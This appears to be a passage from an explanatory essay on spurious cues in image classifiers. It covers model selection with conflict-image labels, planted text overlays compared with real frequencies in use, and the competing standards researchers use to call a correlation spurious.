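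Benchmarks can disagree even when all of them are sound. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which applies the same kind of test to 56 AI benchmarks, notes that weak correlations may reflect the nature of the concept rather than poor measurement. Resistance to spurious cues may be several abilities rather than one. Li and colleagues' UrbanCars results suggest this, since a method that reduced reliance on the background could increase reliance on the second object. If so, a good score on a test with written words would be weak evidence that a classifier resists hospital tokens, even if both tests were sound.

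### Choosing a model with labels nobody would have

Developers train a method with many settings and keep one model. Suppose setting A gives 97% accuracy on images whose overlays match the label and 40% on conflict images, while setting B gives 93% and 75%. A developer whose validation images all have matching overlays will choose A and get 40% on conflict images, while one who consults labelled conflict images will choose B and report 75% for the same method. Much of the reported improvement then comes from using those labels to choose the model.

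*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for coping with shifted data is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The paper compares nine baseline algorithms on seven datasets under three such rules and finds that carefully implemented standard training matches the best results. This doesn't show that standard training is safe against overlays. If Salaudeen and Chiou's audit is right, the spurious cue still helps predict the label in many benchmarks of this kind.

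Bell and colleagues chose models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires images from every group and a label for each overlay. A developer who doesn't know about the overlay has neither, and Delzer and Bender's experience suggests that a handful of conflict images is too few to choose a model reliably. Studies could report two scores for each method, one with settings chosen on ordinary validation data and one with settings chosen on conflict images. The difference would show how much the extra labels help.

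### Planted overlays and real frequencies

The best reason to plant an overlay is that the experimenter knows what changed. If a classifier labels the same face differently when the overlay changes from HAPPY to SAD, the word caused the difference. Comparisons between hospitals don't allow that conclusion, and Salaudeen and Zhang's search can find a troubling subset of X-rays without identifying the cue. Planting also lets an experimenter set the correlation in training and then reverse it completely, which rarely happens in naturally occurring data.

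A score on a conflict test set doesn't show how often conflict images occur in use. Suppose a model classifies 95% of agreeing images and 20% of conflict images correctly. If one image in ten is a conflict image, these images lower its overall accuracy by 7.5 points. If one in a thousand is, they lower it by 0.075 points, or three extra mistakes in 4,000 images. Even a rare mistake may matter a great deal if it is a missed cancer, and past frequencies don't predict future ones if someone adds the misleading words on purpose.

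Planted overlays may also direct effort towards the wrong problem. Image classifiers tend to do worse on household objects from outside Western countries, seemingly for reasons other than spurious cues. Bell and colleagues found a low *K* for Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Methods that perform well on planted cues may therefore do little for these photographs.

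### Who decides that a cue is spurious?

A conflict test counts following the word as a mistake only because its designers decided that the label refers to the face. Bell and Wang extended their study of such decisions to 287 papers. Of their four standards, the most common was whether a correlation holds on new data (44%), followed by relevance (36%), harm (28%) and human-likeness (18%). Some papers used more than one, and only 4% used a causal definition.

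The same cue can pass one of these standards and fail another. The copyright tag on the horse photographs has nothing to do with horses, but it was just as common in the competition's test set, so it would pass if the only requirement were that the correlation hold on new images from that source. Chest drains are likely to accompany treated pneumothorax in many hospitals, and a radiologist would notice them too. They are a bad cue mainly because the system is meant to find patients who haven't been treated yet.

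Bell and Wang find gaps in each standard. Researchers who require a correlation to generalise rarely say which data it should generalise to, and no correlation holds in every dataset. Relevance depends on the available labels. In one ImageNet photograph of a person posing with a fish, only the fish counts as relevant, because "tench" is one of the 1,000 classes and "angler" is not. Researchers who appeal to human vision assume that people see alike, but some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies.

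One proposal is that parties with different interests, including developers and users, should define the tests. For example, a company that sells a pneumothorax detector and the hospital that buys it might disagree about whether to report a separate score for patients without drains.
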